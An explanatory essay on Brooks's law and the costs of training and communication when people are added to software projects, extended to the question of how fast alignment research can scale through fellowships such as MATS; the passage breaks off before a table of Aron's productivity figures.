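# Coordination overhead and diminishing returns from adding people to research projects

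## What Brooks's law claims

Brooks's law is the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. It comes from Frederick P. Brooks Jr. (1931–2022), an American computer scientist who managed the writing of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. The law is probably the best-known answer to the general question of how much sooner a job finishes when more people work on it. A milder and more common answer is that returns diminish, meaning that each added person raises total output by less than the one before. Brooks held that returns can also turn negative, so that an added person lowers total output or delays the finish. He attributed much of the loss to communication overhead, the time team members spend keeping each other informed and fitting their work together.

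The law was first published in December 1974, when the trade magazine *Datamation* ran an extract from a forthcoming book. In the extract, *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1974) stated the law in one line: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." The book came out in 1975 and is still in use. In Fortune's *Quoted Often, Followed Rarely* (2005), Brooks accepted the book's nickname, the bible of software engineering, saying that everybody quotes it and only a few people go by it.

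### OS/360 and the person-month

IBM announced the System/360, a family of compatible computers from small to large, in April 1964. Brooks had run the hardware side. Two months before the announcement, the hardware was on track but the software was "in an utter mess", as he recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Fred Brooks* (2007). He was due to leave in September to start a computer science department at the University of North Carolina, and he offered to work on the software until then. His team drew up a new plan, and its smaller operating systems shipped on schedule in February 1965. The largest did not go well, and Thomas J. Watson Jr., who ran IBM, persuaded Brooks to stay another year. Its first version came out in April or May 1965, but it was slow, and customers waited until November for what Brooks called a respectable one.

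The project was unusually large for its time. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) put its peak workforce at over 1,000, including writers, clerks and machine operators as well as programmers, and the total effort from 1963 through 1966 at about 5,000 person-years. The system was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. According to The Japan Times' *Why big IT projects go wrong* (2013), IBM could afford to keep adding programmers as the schedule slipped, and the problems got worse. Watson later asked Brooks how managing software differed from managing hardware. Brooks had no ready answer, and he said in *An Interview with Fred Brooks*, edited by Shustek, that the book grew out of that question.

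The law began as a manager's judgement about one project. Brooks compared his conclusions with those of people who had run other very large programming efforts, at Bell Laboratories, MIT and elsewhere, but nobody could rerun OS/360 with fewer programmers. The project also had problems besides staffing. When the interviewer asked for his worst decision, Brooks named taking the system's design away from the architecture group and giving it to the operating system manager, which he called a multimillion-dollar mistake. The architecture manager had told him that the product would be equally late and expensive either way, but that the architecture group would get it right.

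Brooks supported his law with an argument instead of a measurement. He began with the person-month (he wrote "man-month"), a unit of effort equal to one person's work for one month. The unit works for payroll, because sixty people for one month cost the same as ten people for six. Brooks wrote that cost varies as the number of people times the number of months, but progress does not. A manager who estimates a job in person-months and then divides by the headcount has assumed that people and months are interchangeable. When the schedule slips, the same assumption makes hiring look like the natural remedy, which Brooks compared to pouring gasoline on a fire.

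### Four kinds of task

Brooks argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can split a task and don't need to communicate with each other. He sketched curves of completion time against number of workers for four cases. Here, W is the work in person-months and n is the number of people.

- Some tasks divide perfectly. Brooks's examples are reaping wheat and picking cotton. The time is W/n, and twice as many pickers clear the field in half the time.
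- Some tasks do not divide at all, because of a sequential constraint: a step that cannot start until another has finished, however many people are available. Here n drops out and the time is constant. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months "no matter how many women are assigned". He thought many software tasks were like this because debugging is sequential.
- Some tasks divide, but the workers have to communicate. If C is the extra effort this takes, the time is (W + C)/n. More people still finish sooner, though by less than an even trade would give.
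- In some tasks the parts depend on each other so heavily that C swamps the gain from dividing the work. Past a certain team size, the curve turns upward and each further person lengthens the job.

Whether the curve turns upward depends on how fast C grows. Brooks treats training as proportional to team size, since every worker has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan. If each person needs t months of training, C is nt and the time is W/n + t. This is longer than W/n, but it keeps falling as n rises. Coordination between every pair of workers grows roughly as the square of the team's size, and any effort that grows faster than n eventually outweighs what dividing the work saves. Brooks judged that building large software systems belongs in this second category. He did not fit the curves to data, and they don't show the team size at which a particular project would start to lose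 time.

These curves also compare teams whose size was set at the start, while the law concerns people who join partway through. When Fortune asked Brooks to explain the law, he talked mostly about the disruption of adding newcomers. Someone has to divide the work again, which can mean moving boundaries between half-built parts. Experienced members have to stop their own work to train the newcomers, because no one else can. The newcomers produce nothing at first, then less than the others, and for a time they also introduce errors into the product. There are also more people to keep informed. Most of these problems come early and the benefits come later, so whether adding people helps depends on how much of the project is left, as it does in Brooks's worked example of a twelve-person-month job that slips by a month. A project that would have gained from a larger team in its first week could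 still lose time if the same people joined in its last quarter.

### Three claims, with different evidence

People cite Brooks for at least three propositions, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The weakest claim is that output per person falls as a team grows. Suppose ten people produce ten units of work a month and twenty produce fifteen. Average output has dropped from 1 unit per person to 0.75, so each unit costs more in wages. Total output has still risen, so a manager who cares only about the completion date should hire the extra ten.

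A stronger claim is that a schedule can shrink only so far. Brooks argued that the number of months depends on the sequential constraints, and the largest useful number of people depends on how many independent subtasks there are. A manager can therefore plan with fewer people and more months, but can shorten the schedule by adding people only up to a point. The anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1995), published twenty years after the original, reported work by the software engineer Barry Boehm on some 63 projects, most of them in aerospace. Boehm found that the cheapest schedule, in months, is about 2.5 times the cube root of the effort in person-months, and that hardly any project succeeded in less than three quarters of that time, however many people it had. For a job of 1,000 person-months, the cheapest schedule is 25 months, with an average staff of 40, and the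 practical minimum is around 19 months.

The floor is good evidence against crash programmes, but the formula does not support a general case for small teams. Under the formula, a job eight times as large takes only twice as long because it employs four times as many people. Brooks also warned that the coefficients would differ for ordinary commercial software.

The strongest claim is the law itself, that adding a person delays completion. Brooks acknowledged that the evidence he collected on this is mixed. Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick simulated a medium-sized software project in which new people had a learning curve and training and communication took time. In their 1991 book, they concluded that adding people to a late project always makes it more expensive but does not always make it finish later. People who joined early had time to make up for the work lost to training and communication,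 but those who joined late often did not. Richard Stutzke reached a similar result with a simpler model and checked it against a real project whose managers doubled the staff after it fell behind schedule and still met the original date. This project shows that the law has exceptions, but not how common they are. Brooks objected that neither model included the work of dividing the job again, which in his experience was often considerable, so both may understate the delay. He continued to defend the law as a "zeroth-order approximation", a rule of thumb to stop managers from hiring by reflex.

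Brooks still did not advocate small teams for large jobs. He calculated how long ten excellent people would take to build OS/360, a job of 5,000 person-years. If each were seven times as productive as a mediocre programmer, and the communication they avoided gave another factor of seven, they would need 5,000/(10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, by which time the product might be obsolete. He called this dilemma cruel, and favoured a solution from another software engineer, Harlan Mills. Mills proposed splitting a large job among teams and having one person in each team design and write the program while the others support that person, as a surgical team supports a surgeon.

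### One project or a whole field

Brooks's law concerns people who join a single project with one product. Someone who joins a research field can instead start a separate project, so nobody has to hand over half-finished work, and most people already in the field can carry on as before. Fields lose effort in other ways, for instance when two groups unknowingly do the same work.

Brooks saw something like this in open-source software, where volunteers write programs and share the code. He told Fortune that many people build rival versions of a component and the users in effect vote on them. He thought this worked best when the builders were also the users, and he would not have wanted an air-traffic-control system built that way, because its parts have to fit together too tightly. He said in the same interview that the law depends heavily on how much information people have to communicate.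 Doubling the number of researchers in a field could thus bring the first success sooner without changing the speed of any existing project, if the newcomers try approaches that nobody else was trying. It could also double the number of papers without bringing the most important result any closer.

### What Brooks left out

Brooks introduced the law with the words "oversimplifying outrageously", and he limited it to projects that are already late. A project can be late only if somebody has set a date and can tell how far the work has come. Brooks insisted that milestones be concrete, sharply defined events, such as a debugged version passing all its test cases, because people who report vaguer ones deceive themselves. He remarked that coding is "90% finished" for half of the total coding time.

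Brooks's rule for scheduling a software task gave a third of the time to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing the components and a quarter to testing the whole system. The planning share looked generous at the time, but Brooks said that it was barely enough for a solid specification, and not enough for "research or exploration of totally new techniques". His scheduling rule therefore assumes that this kind of research has already been done or is on someone else's schedule, though he never said that research is exempt from the law.

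A well-specified task is one whose goal, parts and test of success somebody can write down before work starts, such as writing a compiler for an existing programming language. In open-ended research, finding the right question, method or test of success is part of the job. One example is working out how people could supervise an AI system that is better than they are at a task, because it is not yet clear what a solution would look like or how anyone would check it.

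That example comes from alignment research, which is research on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. A more everyday example is training a chatbot to stop telling users what they want to hear. Many people in the field expect very capable systems within years, so it matters whether hiring more researchers can make up for a shortage of time. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, thinks it mostly cannot, because skilled alignment researchers seldom speed up each other's work. The essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is much more optimistic about scaling up. It treats the alignment of superhuman systems as a solvable machine-learning problem and calls for an effort far larger than that of the roughly 300 full-time technical researchers counted in an estimate that is now old.

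Part of the disagreement is about what alignment research consists of. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* separates empirical work, much of which resembles normal science, from conceptual work, where people check ideas mainly by thinking about them. It predicts that AI systems will do "a huge amount of work" of the empirical kind, and that this will help with automating the rest. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, accepts that AI is rapidly taking over technical execution, but argues that the scarce work comes earlier, in turning a vague worry into a precise question and judging which questions matter, and that funders should stop paying for more capacity to implement.

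## The time it takes to train newcomers

Brooks used an example to show how training newcomers can delay a project. A manager estimates a job at 12 person-months and gives it to three people for four months, with a milestone at the end of each month. The team reaches the first milestone a month late, at the end of month 2. If the manager misjudged only that first part, 9 person-months remain. Finishing in the two months left would take four and a half people, so the manager adds two. One of the three veterans spends month 3 training them. According to Brooks, the product then comes out just as late as it would have without them.

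Training alone does not produce that result. During month 3, the other two veterans complete 2 person-months of work, which leaves 7. Five trained people need 7/5 = 1.4 months for that, so they finish at month 4.4. Without the newcomers, the original three need 9/3 = 3 months and finish at month 5. Adding the newcomers therefore saves 0.6 months, although the project misses its deadline.

For the enlarged team to finish at month 5, it would need to have 10 person-months of work left at the end of month 3 instead of 7. In his text, Brooks gives two reasons for the extra work. Someone has to re-divide the job from three parts into five, which wastes some finished work, and testing the whole system takes longer. He didn't quantify either, writing only that "substantially more" than 7 person-months would remain. The caption under his chart mentions only the month of training, so a reader who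 knows the example from the chart will blame training for a delay it doesn't cause.

Brooks also calculated that four newcomers would save the original date if training were the only cost. One veteran trains them while the other two keep working, which again leaves 7 person-months of work for the team of seven to finish in month 4. This works only if one veteran can train four people as easily as two. If every pair of newcomers needs its own trainer, 8 person-months remain and the team finishes about four days late.

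Brooks left a harder case as an exercise for the reader. Suppose the manager misjudged the whole job by as much as the first part, and it really takes 24 person-months. Then 18 remain, and the original three would finish at month 8. The manager needs nine people to meet the deadline, so he adds six. Even if all three veterans stop work for a month to train them, the nine then do the 18 person-months in two months and finish at month 5. Brooks was sure that the enlarged team would deliver a worse product, and later than the original three would alone. To finish later, the team would need more than 27 extra person-months for re-dividing the work, testing and communication, over twice the original estimate for the whole job. Brooks may have seen projects where this happened, but his example gives no reason to expect it.

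### The break-even rule

The same arithmetic gives a general rule. Let r be the ramp-up time, the time a newcomer needs before working at full productivity. Let m be the share of a veteran's time that each newcomer takes up during that period, and T the time the existing team would need to finish alone. By time T, a newcomer has done T − r months of useful work and has cost the team rm months of a veteran's work. The newcomer brings the finish forward if the first quantity is larger than the second, which means

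T > r(1 + m).

In Brooks's example, r is one month and m is a half, so the threshold is 1.5 months. The team had 3 months to go, so each newcomer would have put the project 1.5 person-months ahead, and the two together 3. Brooks's conclusion holds only if re-dividing the work and testing use up those 3 person-months. A manager who counts from the decision to hire also has to add the hiring delay to the threshold.

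*How to avoid being a victim of Brooks' law* (Shape of Code, 2014), by the software researcher Derek Jones, derives a slightly more general form of the condition that allows for newcomers who never match the veterans. The time left after training has to exceed the effort that training takes from the team, divided by the newcomer's later output per unit of time. If a newcomer ends up at a fraction p of a veteran's output, the rule becomes T > r(1 + m/p). Brooks's two newcomers would have to reach a quarter of a veteran's output to be worth adding. Jones mentions a possible 5:1 difference in performance between software developers, so a newcomer from the bottom of that range would delay Brooks's project even if the work didn't have to be re-divided.

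Jones acknowledged that the formula's inputs are hard to measure. Newcomers improve gradually and may contribute a little during training, so r has no clear end point. A manager could log every conversation between a newcomer and a veteran, but the log would miss delays to people waiting for the veteran's own work. When many newcomers arrive at once, these small delays could stop a project. As of 2014, Jones had found no usable data on training in software projects. Brooks's figures of one month and one trainer are also assumptions, chosen to illustrate his argument.

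Managers can influence both numbers. In a comment on Jones's post, Lutz Prechelt described a practice called "Child Care", in which one veteran takes all the newcomers' questions so nobody else has to stop work. He paired it with giving newcomers tasks they can almost do alone.

The design of the software also affects how long training takes. On OS/360, Brooks wanted every programmer to see all the material, and the project workbook grew to more than 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas argued that programmers should see only the interfaces of parts they had not written. This approach gives a newcomer much less to read. Brooks at first dismissed the idea as a recipe for disaster, but in *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, a chapter he added in 1995, he conceded that Parnas was right.

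Newcomers need more than reading, though. Shape of Code attributes most of the training time to learning the assumptions and goals behind the code, which are scattered among the people on the team. Brooks had some evidence that such knowledge is hard to pass on. He had watched about half a dozen projects move from one laboratory to another, and in every case the new team in effect started over, despite having good documentation, some well-advanced designs and a few people from the old team. He blamed the break-up of a close-knit team, but the cases fit equally well with the simpler explanation that nobody had written down why things were the way they were.

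On a large project, training also limits how fast the workforce can grow. Brooks quoted an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can grow by about 30% a year, because faster growth strains the informal structure through which people keep in touch. F. J. Corbató of MIT warned him to expect a turnover of 20% a year. At both rates, a project of 100 people has to take in 50 newcomers in a year, 30 to grow and 20 to replace those who leave.

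### Simulated projects

Nobody can run the same project twice with different hiring policies, so the most detailed evidence comes from simulation. *On the portability of quantitative software estimation models* (Abdel-Hamid and Madnick, 1988) describes an early version of the work that Brooks later discussed. Its model is based on 27 interviews with project managers in five organisations, supplemented by published findings. In the model, hiring, training, programming, testing and replanning all affect one another. For instance, when reported progress falls behind the plan, the simulated manager can hire, extend the schedule or do both.

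They ran one example project, of 64,000 program instructions, under three hiring policies. The base case follows a large American minicomputer manufacturer. Its managers hired freely early on but became reluctant once the time remaining fell below one and a half times the total time needed to hire someone and bring them to full productivity. If hiring takes 40 working days and reaching full productivity takes another 80, managers become reluctant 180 working days before the expected finish and stop hiring 36 working days before it.

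A second policy fixes the team's size at the start and hires only to replace people who leave. A third policy, from a growing consulting company, leaves the training delay out of the calculation, so managers keep hiring freely until only 60 working days appear to remain. Dividing effort by duration gives the average team size under each policy.

| Hiring policy | Effort (person-days) | Duration (days) | Average team |
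|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed team | 3,559 | 488 | 7.3 |
| Base case | 3,795 | 430 | 8.8 |
| Late hiring | 4,322 | 373 | 11.6 |

The more willing managers were to hire, the sooner the project finished and the more person-days it took. Moving from the fixed team to the base case saved 58 days for 236 extra person-days, about 4 for each day saved. Moving from the base case to late hiring saved another 57 days for 527 more person-days, about 9 for each day saved. Returns diminished steeply but never turned negative. The total saving, a little under a quarter of the schedule, is close to the limit in Boehm's data on schedule compression.

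The figures don't refute Brooks, however. Each policy governs hiring over the whole project, so people who joined with plenty of time left may have made up for others who joined too late to be useful. A run that added five people in the last two months would be a more direct test.

The consulting company had a backlog of work, so people who learned the trade on one project would be useful on the next. This was a reason for its policy that the project's own accounts leave out. The project paid for the training, and the company kept benefiting from it. A manager who cares about a single delivery date and one who cares about the whole company can therefore disagree about a late hire even if they agree on all the numbers.

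In another run of their model, Abdel-Hamid and Madnick assigned everyone to the project half-time, which roughly doubles the number of people needed for the same hours. Total effort rose by 22%, to 4,641 person-days. About 90% of the increase came from communication and the resulting loss of productivity. Only about 10%, some 85 person-days, came from training, which is roughly 2% of the base-case effort even with twice as many people to train.

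The increases in labor also compound. A plan that shifted effort from design and coding to testing and quality checks raised total labor by 17%, largely because it needed a bigger team to keep the same schedule. Combining that plan with half-time staffing and late hiring brought the total to 7,316 person-days, nearly twice the base case. Multiplying the three separate increases would have given a total of about 6,200.

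*The dynamics of software project staffing* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989) applied the model more directly to Brooks's claim, simulating the staffing of a real project to test how far people and months were interchangeable on it. A companion study, *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1989), found that the rates at which people leave, join and become productive can raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%. Teaching time was a small part of the cost in the half-time run, but slow assimilation and high turnover together can be very expensive.

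A later simulation by Hsia, Hsu and Kung supported the conclusion of Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's 1991 book that hiring late always raises a project's cost but does not always delay it. In the simulation, late hiring caused delay only when enough of the project's tasks had to be done in sequence. Agreement between these models is weaker evidence than agreement between field studies would be, because the modellers chose how long newcomers take to learn and how much help they need, and similar assumptions will give similar results.

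### When the remaining time is wrong

The break-even rule needs a value for T, and the manager of a late project seldom has a good one. Steve McConnell, a software engineer and writer, based his case against Brooks' law on this problem. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) describes a typical twelve-month project. In month 9, the manager suggests adding two people, but the developers reply that they are 75% done and that newcomers would only slow them down. In month 11, the team admits that it will miss the date, and the manager adds two people and promises delivery in month 14. The team delivers the software in month 16 with much of its functionality missing, and the developers blame the manager for ignoring Brooks.

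McConnell pointed out that the project was late only relative to a deadline of month 14, which nobody had good grounds for choosing. He cited a Standish Group survey in which the average business system overran its original schedule by 120%, even though more than half of the late projects had cut features. Without a sound estimate, nobody could know when the original team would have finished alone.

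McConnell had also seen many projects slip by three weeks at the planned release date and then keep slipping for six months or more. If new people take a month and a half to make up for the time spent training them, refusing their help is sensible with three weeks left but makes the project later with six months left. Brooks's own exercise, where the whole estimate is too low, is a case of this kind and, considering only training time, supports McConnell.

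McConnell's second objection is weaker. He called Brooks's month of training "absurdly conservative", arguing that three people could hardly do enough in two months for a newcomer to need a month to learn it. This assumes that newcomers only have to catch up on finished work, but they also have to learn the tools, the subject and the reasons for the design, and much of that takes as long in month 2 as in month 10. McConnell had no measurements of training time either.

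His conclusion that the additional people "will help, not hurt" also goes further than his argument. Without knowing when the original team would have finished, nobody can say that the newcomers brought the date forward. The projects with the worst estimates are also often badly run in other ways. McConnell wrote that well-controlled projects have better documentation and designs, which make newcomers easier to train and tasks easier to divide. So on a chaotic project, T is longer than the manager thinks, but r and m are probably larger too. Some of the months missing from the estimate may also be spent on debugging that only the people who wrote the code can do.

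Even so, he was right that progress reports are a poor basis for applying Brooks's law, and that people who take them at face value will turn down extra staff who would have helped. He accepted that every project eventually reaches a point where adding people is counterproductive, but disagreed with Brooks about how early it comes. In a British study he cited, about half the managers of runaway projects had tried adding staff, so many were not following the law.

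### Newcomers to alignment research

People who enter alignment research by starting new projects mostly avoid the largest source of overhead in Brooks's example, which is re-dividing the work. They still need time to ramp up, and someone still has to teach them. T becomes the time until the field needs results, which depends on how soon one expects dangerous systems.

The largest set of figures on these newcomers comes from MATS, a fellowship that pairs them with experienced researchers. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a main phase of 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research under one or more mentors. Fellows who show promise can apply for a further 6 to 12 months with continued mentoring, and about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts got the extension. A fellow who does both phases spends roughly 9 to 15 months under supervision. That length reflects what the organisers think people need, and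 nobody has measured when fellows stop needing supervision.

Publications give another rough indication of r. MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and a 2026 analysis broke down 106 responses by cohort. In the eighth cohort, which ran at about the time of the survey, 12 of 33 respondents reported a publication after joining. The figure was 22 of 30 for the seventh cohort, half a year earlier, and 17 of 23 for the sixth. So a clear majority had a paper within about nine months of starting, and the share hardly rose after that.

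The numbers are small, and successful alumni were more likely to reply. A paper written with a mentor also shows that a newcomer can contribute, which is easier than working alone. Plausibly, r is some months for useful work on a mentor's agenda and a year or more for independent research.

Even with the longer figure, training newcomers can pay off if the field has several years. Suppose r is a year and m, the share of a mentor's time each newcomer takes up, is a tenth. The threshold r(1 + m) is then about 13 months, and it rises to 18 months if m is a half. On these assumptions, training a newcomer who starts in January 2027 would pay off for someone who expects to need the results in 2030, but not for someone who expects to need them by the end of 2027.

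m matters more for how many people the field can train at once. If experienced researchers spend a share s of their time on training, each can bring s/(rm) newcomers to full productivity a year, with r in years. In Brooks's example, a veteran who spent a fifth of the year on training could train almost five people, because each newcomer takes up half of the veteran's time for only one month. If r is a year and m is a fifth, the same amount of training time brings one newcomer to full productivity.

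According to MATS, a cohort has around 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows for each mentor. Mentors might be able to take on more fellows than this. Many have full-time jobs at AI companies and research organisations, and the analysis doesn't include how many hours they spend mentoring.

MATS also spares mentors some of the work. It supplies research managers, an arrangement similar to the one Prechelt described for software teams, and uses language models to screen and score applications before mentors see them. The screening saves mentors real time, since about 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers. The break-even rule doesn't count the time spent choosing whom to train.

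### Contributors and research leads

The limit on training matters most if the people who train newcomers are also the people the field most lacks. In *Parallelizing AI alignment research* (2023), Ryan Kidd, then a co-director of MATS, argued that they are. He distinguished research contributors, such as engineers who run experiments, from research leads, who choose a problem and can explain how solving it would reduce risk. He thought that more contributors speed up a given line of work, while more leads allow more lines of work at the same time. He thought the field needed more leads because existing teams might not have enough time to proceed step by step, and because different approaches would fail in different ways.

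One of his examples was Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit that had shrunk partly because it could not hire or train enough research managers. Another was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where one researcher joined during a long hiring freeze and the institute immediately hired five more people. He also said that few new organisations had appeared despite a great deal of interest. The memo, from May 2023, was a list of points for discussion, so it shows what an informed organiser believed and doesn't measure a shortage. The five hires still illustrate the claim well, because the positions opened only once someone was there to lead.

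The 2026 figures are consistent with Kidd's view but don't settle it. The programme had about eighteen applicants for every place, so lack of interest isn't what limits it. The limit could be mentors or money. MATS offers each fellow in its winter 2027 round a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 worth of computing, along with housing and food. There may also be too few good applicants, and MATS itself describes the field as constrained by talent. But after the first two stages of selection, about 600 applicants were left for about 120 offers, and mentors put the lower-ranked of their applicants on a waiting list. This suggests that there were more acceptable candidates than places, though a waiting list doesn't show how good the people on it are. MATS has since moved from two cohorts a year to three, so it evidently thinks it can find more mentoring time.

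A shortage of leads would also be slow to fix. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in alignment, transparency and security, but only around 10% have co-founded an organisation or research team. If each mentor trains one newcomer a year and one newcomer in ten becomes a mentor, the number of mentors grows by 10% a year, a third of the rate Vyssotsky thought a large software project could absorb. The real rate is probably higher, since people also become leads inside existing organisations, but it will lag well behind the growth in contributors.

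Kidd says leads are slow to train because much of what mentors know is hard to put into words, and because alignment research has little "ground truth" compared with ordinary science. A new programmer can run the test suite and find out within minutes that a change was wrong. Someone working on how to supervise systems more capable than people has no such test, and often has to ask a mentor whether an idea is promising. This reliance on mentors makes m large. It also makes r long, because the newcomer has to see many of a mentor's judgements before being able to predict them.

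This affects the break-even rule, which assumes that the teaching stops when ramp-up ends. Suppose a trained newcomer still needs a share c of the mentor's time. The net gain per month is then p − c, where p is the newcomer's output as a fraction of the mentor's, and the rule becomes T > r(1 + m/(p − c)). If c is larger than p, the project never breaks even, however distant the deadline. For example, someone who produces a fifth of the mentor's output but takes up a quarter of the mentor's time slows the research down for as long as the arrangement lasts. Returns would then be negative even though the project isn't late. The arrangement can still be worthwhile if the newcomer eventually learns to work alone, for the same reason that the consulting company trained people on projects that were nearly over.

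Short empirical projects require much less training. A fellow who tests a known method on a new model can start with a small body of code and a question that someone else has made precise, and can see within days whether the experiment works, so r and m are probably close to their values in software. Kidd noted that two courses in machine-learning engineering for alignment, MLAB and ARENA, could run at scale and be copied elsewhere because their tutors need to know machine learning, which many people do, but need not be alignment researchers. AI agents, which need little onboarding, are doing a growing share of this work. However, a supervisor still has to choose the fellow's question, so a field that adds only people who can do this kind of project will use up its leads' time choosing questions.

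Mentors can also benefit from training newcomers. Kidd reported that MATS scholars had usefully criticized their own mentors' research agendas, and he wanted newcomers to learn how their mentors think without deferring to them. A newcomer who talks a mentor out of a mistaken approach may save the mentor more time than the training took. This is less likely in the last two months of a software project, when the design is fixed. Stutzke advised late arrivals to fit in with the team's way of working and not try to improve it.

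In the alumni survey, 32 respondents said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, more than named any other benefit in MATS's list. Thirty named a stronger résumé, 24 named professional connections, and 21 named a reference from a mentor. Together, these three benefits received more than twice as many mentions as skills. If much of the benefit is that employers can tell who is capable, the programme shortens the search for researchers as well as their training, and some of the people it counts as trained could already do the work when they arrived.

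## The cost of communication within a team

Training ends once newcomers know the project, but people on a larger team have more colleagues to keep informed for as long as the work lasts. Brooks thought this communication was a heavier burden than training. His argument starts from the number of pairs in a team, which is n(n − 1)/2 for n people, because each person has n − 1 colleagues and each pair includes two people. Three people form three pairs, and ten form 45. The team of about a thousand people who worked on OS/360 at its peak contained about half a million pairs.

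According to Brooks, the effort grows as fast as this formula predicts only if each part of the task must be coordinated separately with every other part. Sixty cotton pickers form 1,770 pairs, but hardly any of those pairs have anything to discuss. The formula can also underestimate the effort. Brooks noted that coordination is harder still when three or four people have to settle something together, and ten people can form 120 groups of three.

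### A model of team output

The count gives the number of links between people but not their cost. Suppose each link takes up a share c of the working time of both people. Each member then spends c(n − 1) on communication, and the team's total output is

n(1 − c(n − 1)),

where one unit is the output of a full-time worker who never has to talk to anyone. The table uses c = 0.02, or 48 minutes of a 40-hour week for each colleague. That value is only an illustration.

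| People | Pairs | Time each spends communicating | Total output | Added by the last person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 8% | 4.6 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 45 | 18% | 8.2 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 190 | 38% | 12.4 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 300 | 48% | 13.0 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 435 | 58% | 12.6 | −0.16 |
| 40 | 780 | 78% | 8.8 | −0.56 |

Average output per person falls from the second member onwards, but total output rises until the team has about 25 members. The same assumption therefore produces diminishing returns in a small team and negative returns in a large one. The nth person adds 1 − 2c(n − 1) to total output. Half of the loss is the newcomer's own time, and the other half is spread over everyone else. The thirtieth member gets 42% of a week's work done but lowers the total, because the other 29 together lose 58% of a week.

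The best team size is roughly 1/(2c), so halving c, the share of a person's time that each link takes, doubles the largest useful team. At that size, people spend about half their time communicating, whatever c is. Before a real team got that large, its members would probably start skipping meetings and stop reading each other's messages. They would spend less time talking, but more of their work wouldn't fit together, and the model doesn't account for that loss.

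It also treats headcount as the only thing that matters. This is more reasonable than it may seem, because in Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's half-time staffing simulation, a larger team needed more effort to do the same job, mostly because of communication.

### Smaller groups

The 25 people could instead be divided into five groups of five, with one lead in each. Members would talk to everyone in their own group, and only the leads would talk across groups. Each group has 10 links and the leads have another 10 among themselves, for a total of 60 instead of 300. Communication then takes 2.4 people's worth of time, and output rises from 13 to 22.6.

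Most of that gain comes from people no longer sharing information. Between any two groups, 25 pairs of people used to talk to each other. If the two leads had to relay everything those pairs discussed, and each conversation took as long as before, it would take half of each lead's week. Each lead deals with four other groups, so the relaying would take 200% of the lead's time. The arrangement works only if nearly all of the old conversation was unnecessary, or if a lead can summarize it in a few sentences without losing anything important.

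Two groups can save a lot of time by not talking to each other, but they sometimes fail to share something important, and the omission can go unnoticed until someone puts their parts together. Softpanorama's *Conway law* gives the example of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter, which was lost after one team worked in US customary units and another in metric.

The manager therefore has to find boundaries that little information needs to cross. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, argued that splitting a program into modules can shorten its development, but that the benefit depends on how it is split. He preferred to put each decision that was likely to change inside a single module and hide it from the others. If designers instead make the obvious choice and follow the order of processing, with one module to read the data, another to sort it and another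 to print it, all three depend on how the program stores its data, and a change in the storage format involves every group.

Hiding such decisions is meant to keep the interfaces stable. An interface is what the builders of one module may rely on about another, and if it stays fixed, two groups have to agree on it only once. Suppose each pair of people needs k person-months of discussion over the whole project. Brooks's formula for the time, (W + C)/n, then becomes W/n + k(n − 1)/2, which is shortest when n = √(2W/k). If k is half a person-month, the best team for a job of 100 person-months has 20 people and finishes in just under 10 months. For a job four times as large, the best team has 40. If the interfaces keep changing, communication between each pair takes up a share of every week instead, and the best team stays at about 25 however large the job is.

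### Conway's law and the chief programmer

Dividing a team also affects what it can build. In *How Do Committees Invent?*, Conway (1968) argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structure. If two parts of a system connect, their designers must have agreed on an interface; otherwise they had nothing to negotiate. A diagram of the system will therefore look like a diagram of who talked to whom, with some parts merged where one group designed several. In one of Conway's examples, a research organisation assigned five people to a COBOL compiler and three to an ALGOL compiler. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

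*Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because, as Conway recalled, the editors thought he had not proved his thesis. *Datamation* published it, and Brooks later named the thesis Conway's law. The editors had a point, since the compiler example is an anecdote. Conway also conceded in a footnote that his claim might be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation.

Colfer and Baldwin (2016) later tested the idea more systematically in *The mirroring hypothesis*, a review of 142 empirical studies. They found that the pattern was common within and between firms but not universal. Studies of open collaborative projects, most of them in software, did not support it. In an earlier version, *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (2010), they had found support in 69% of cases and suggested that some groups coordinate through "actionable transparency" instead, which roughly means that people can see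 the current state of the design and change it themselves. A programmer who can read a colleague's code may not need to ask about it, but reading also takes time, so transparency lowers c without removing the links.

Conway's advice that managers keep their organisations lean and flexible matters more for research than the resemblance itself. He argued that dividing up a team rules out some designs, because the people who would have to work together on them don't talk. The first design is almost never the best one, and when the concept changes, people need to talk to different colleagues. For fast-moving industries, Colfer and Baldwin similarly recommend that people know more about neighbouring work than their own tasks require.

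Brooks was more concerned with having few people do the design. In Mills's surgical teams, the chief programmer has about nine helpers, who do jobs such as testing the program, building tools and keeping records. If they deal only with the chief, 9 pairs of people need to communicate instead of 45. Brooks pointed out that a project of 200 people organised this way has to coordinate only 20 minds, which means 190 pairs instead of 19,900.

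At 2% per link, a chief with nine helpers and 19 fellow chiefs still spends 56% of the week on communication. Brooks also wanted one architect to design the whole system from the top down, which would spare the chiefs some of this communication. The arrangement therefore depends on someone understanding the whole problem well enough to design a solution before the teams start.

### What the early productivity figures show

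The best-known numbers on interaction come from Joel Aron, a manager at IBM, who studied nine large systems. Each had more than 25 programmers and 30,000 instructions. Brooks reported Aron's figures for design and programming work:

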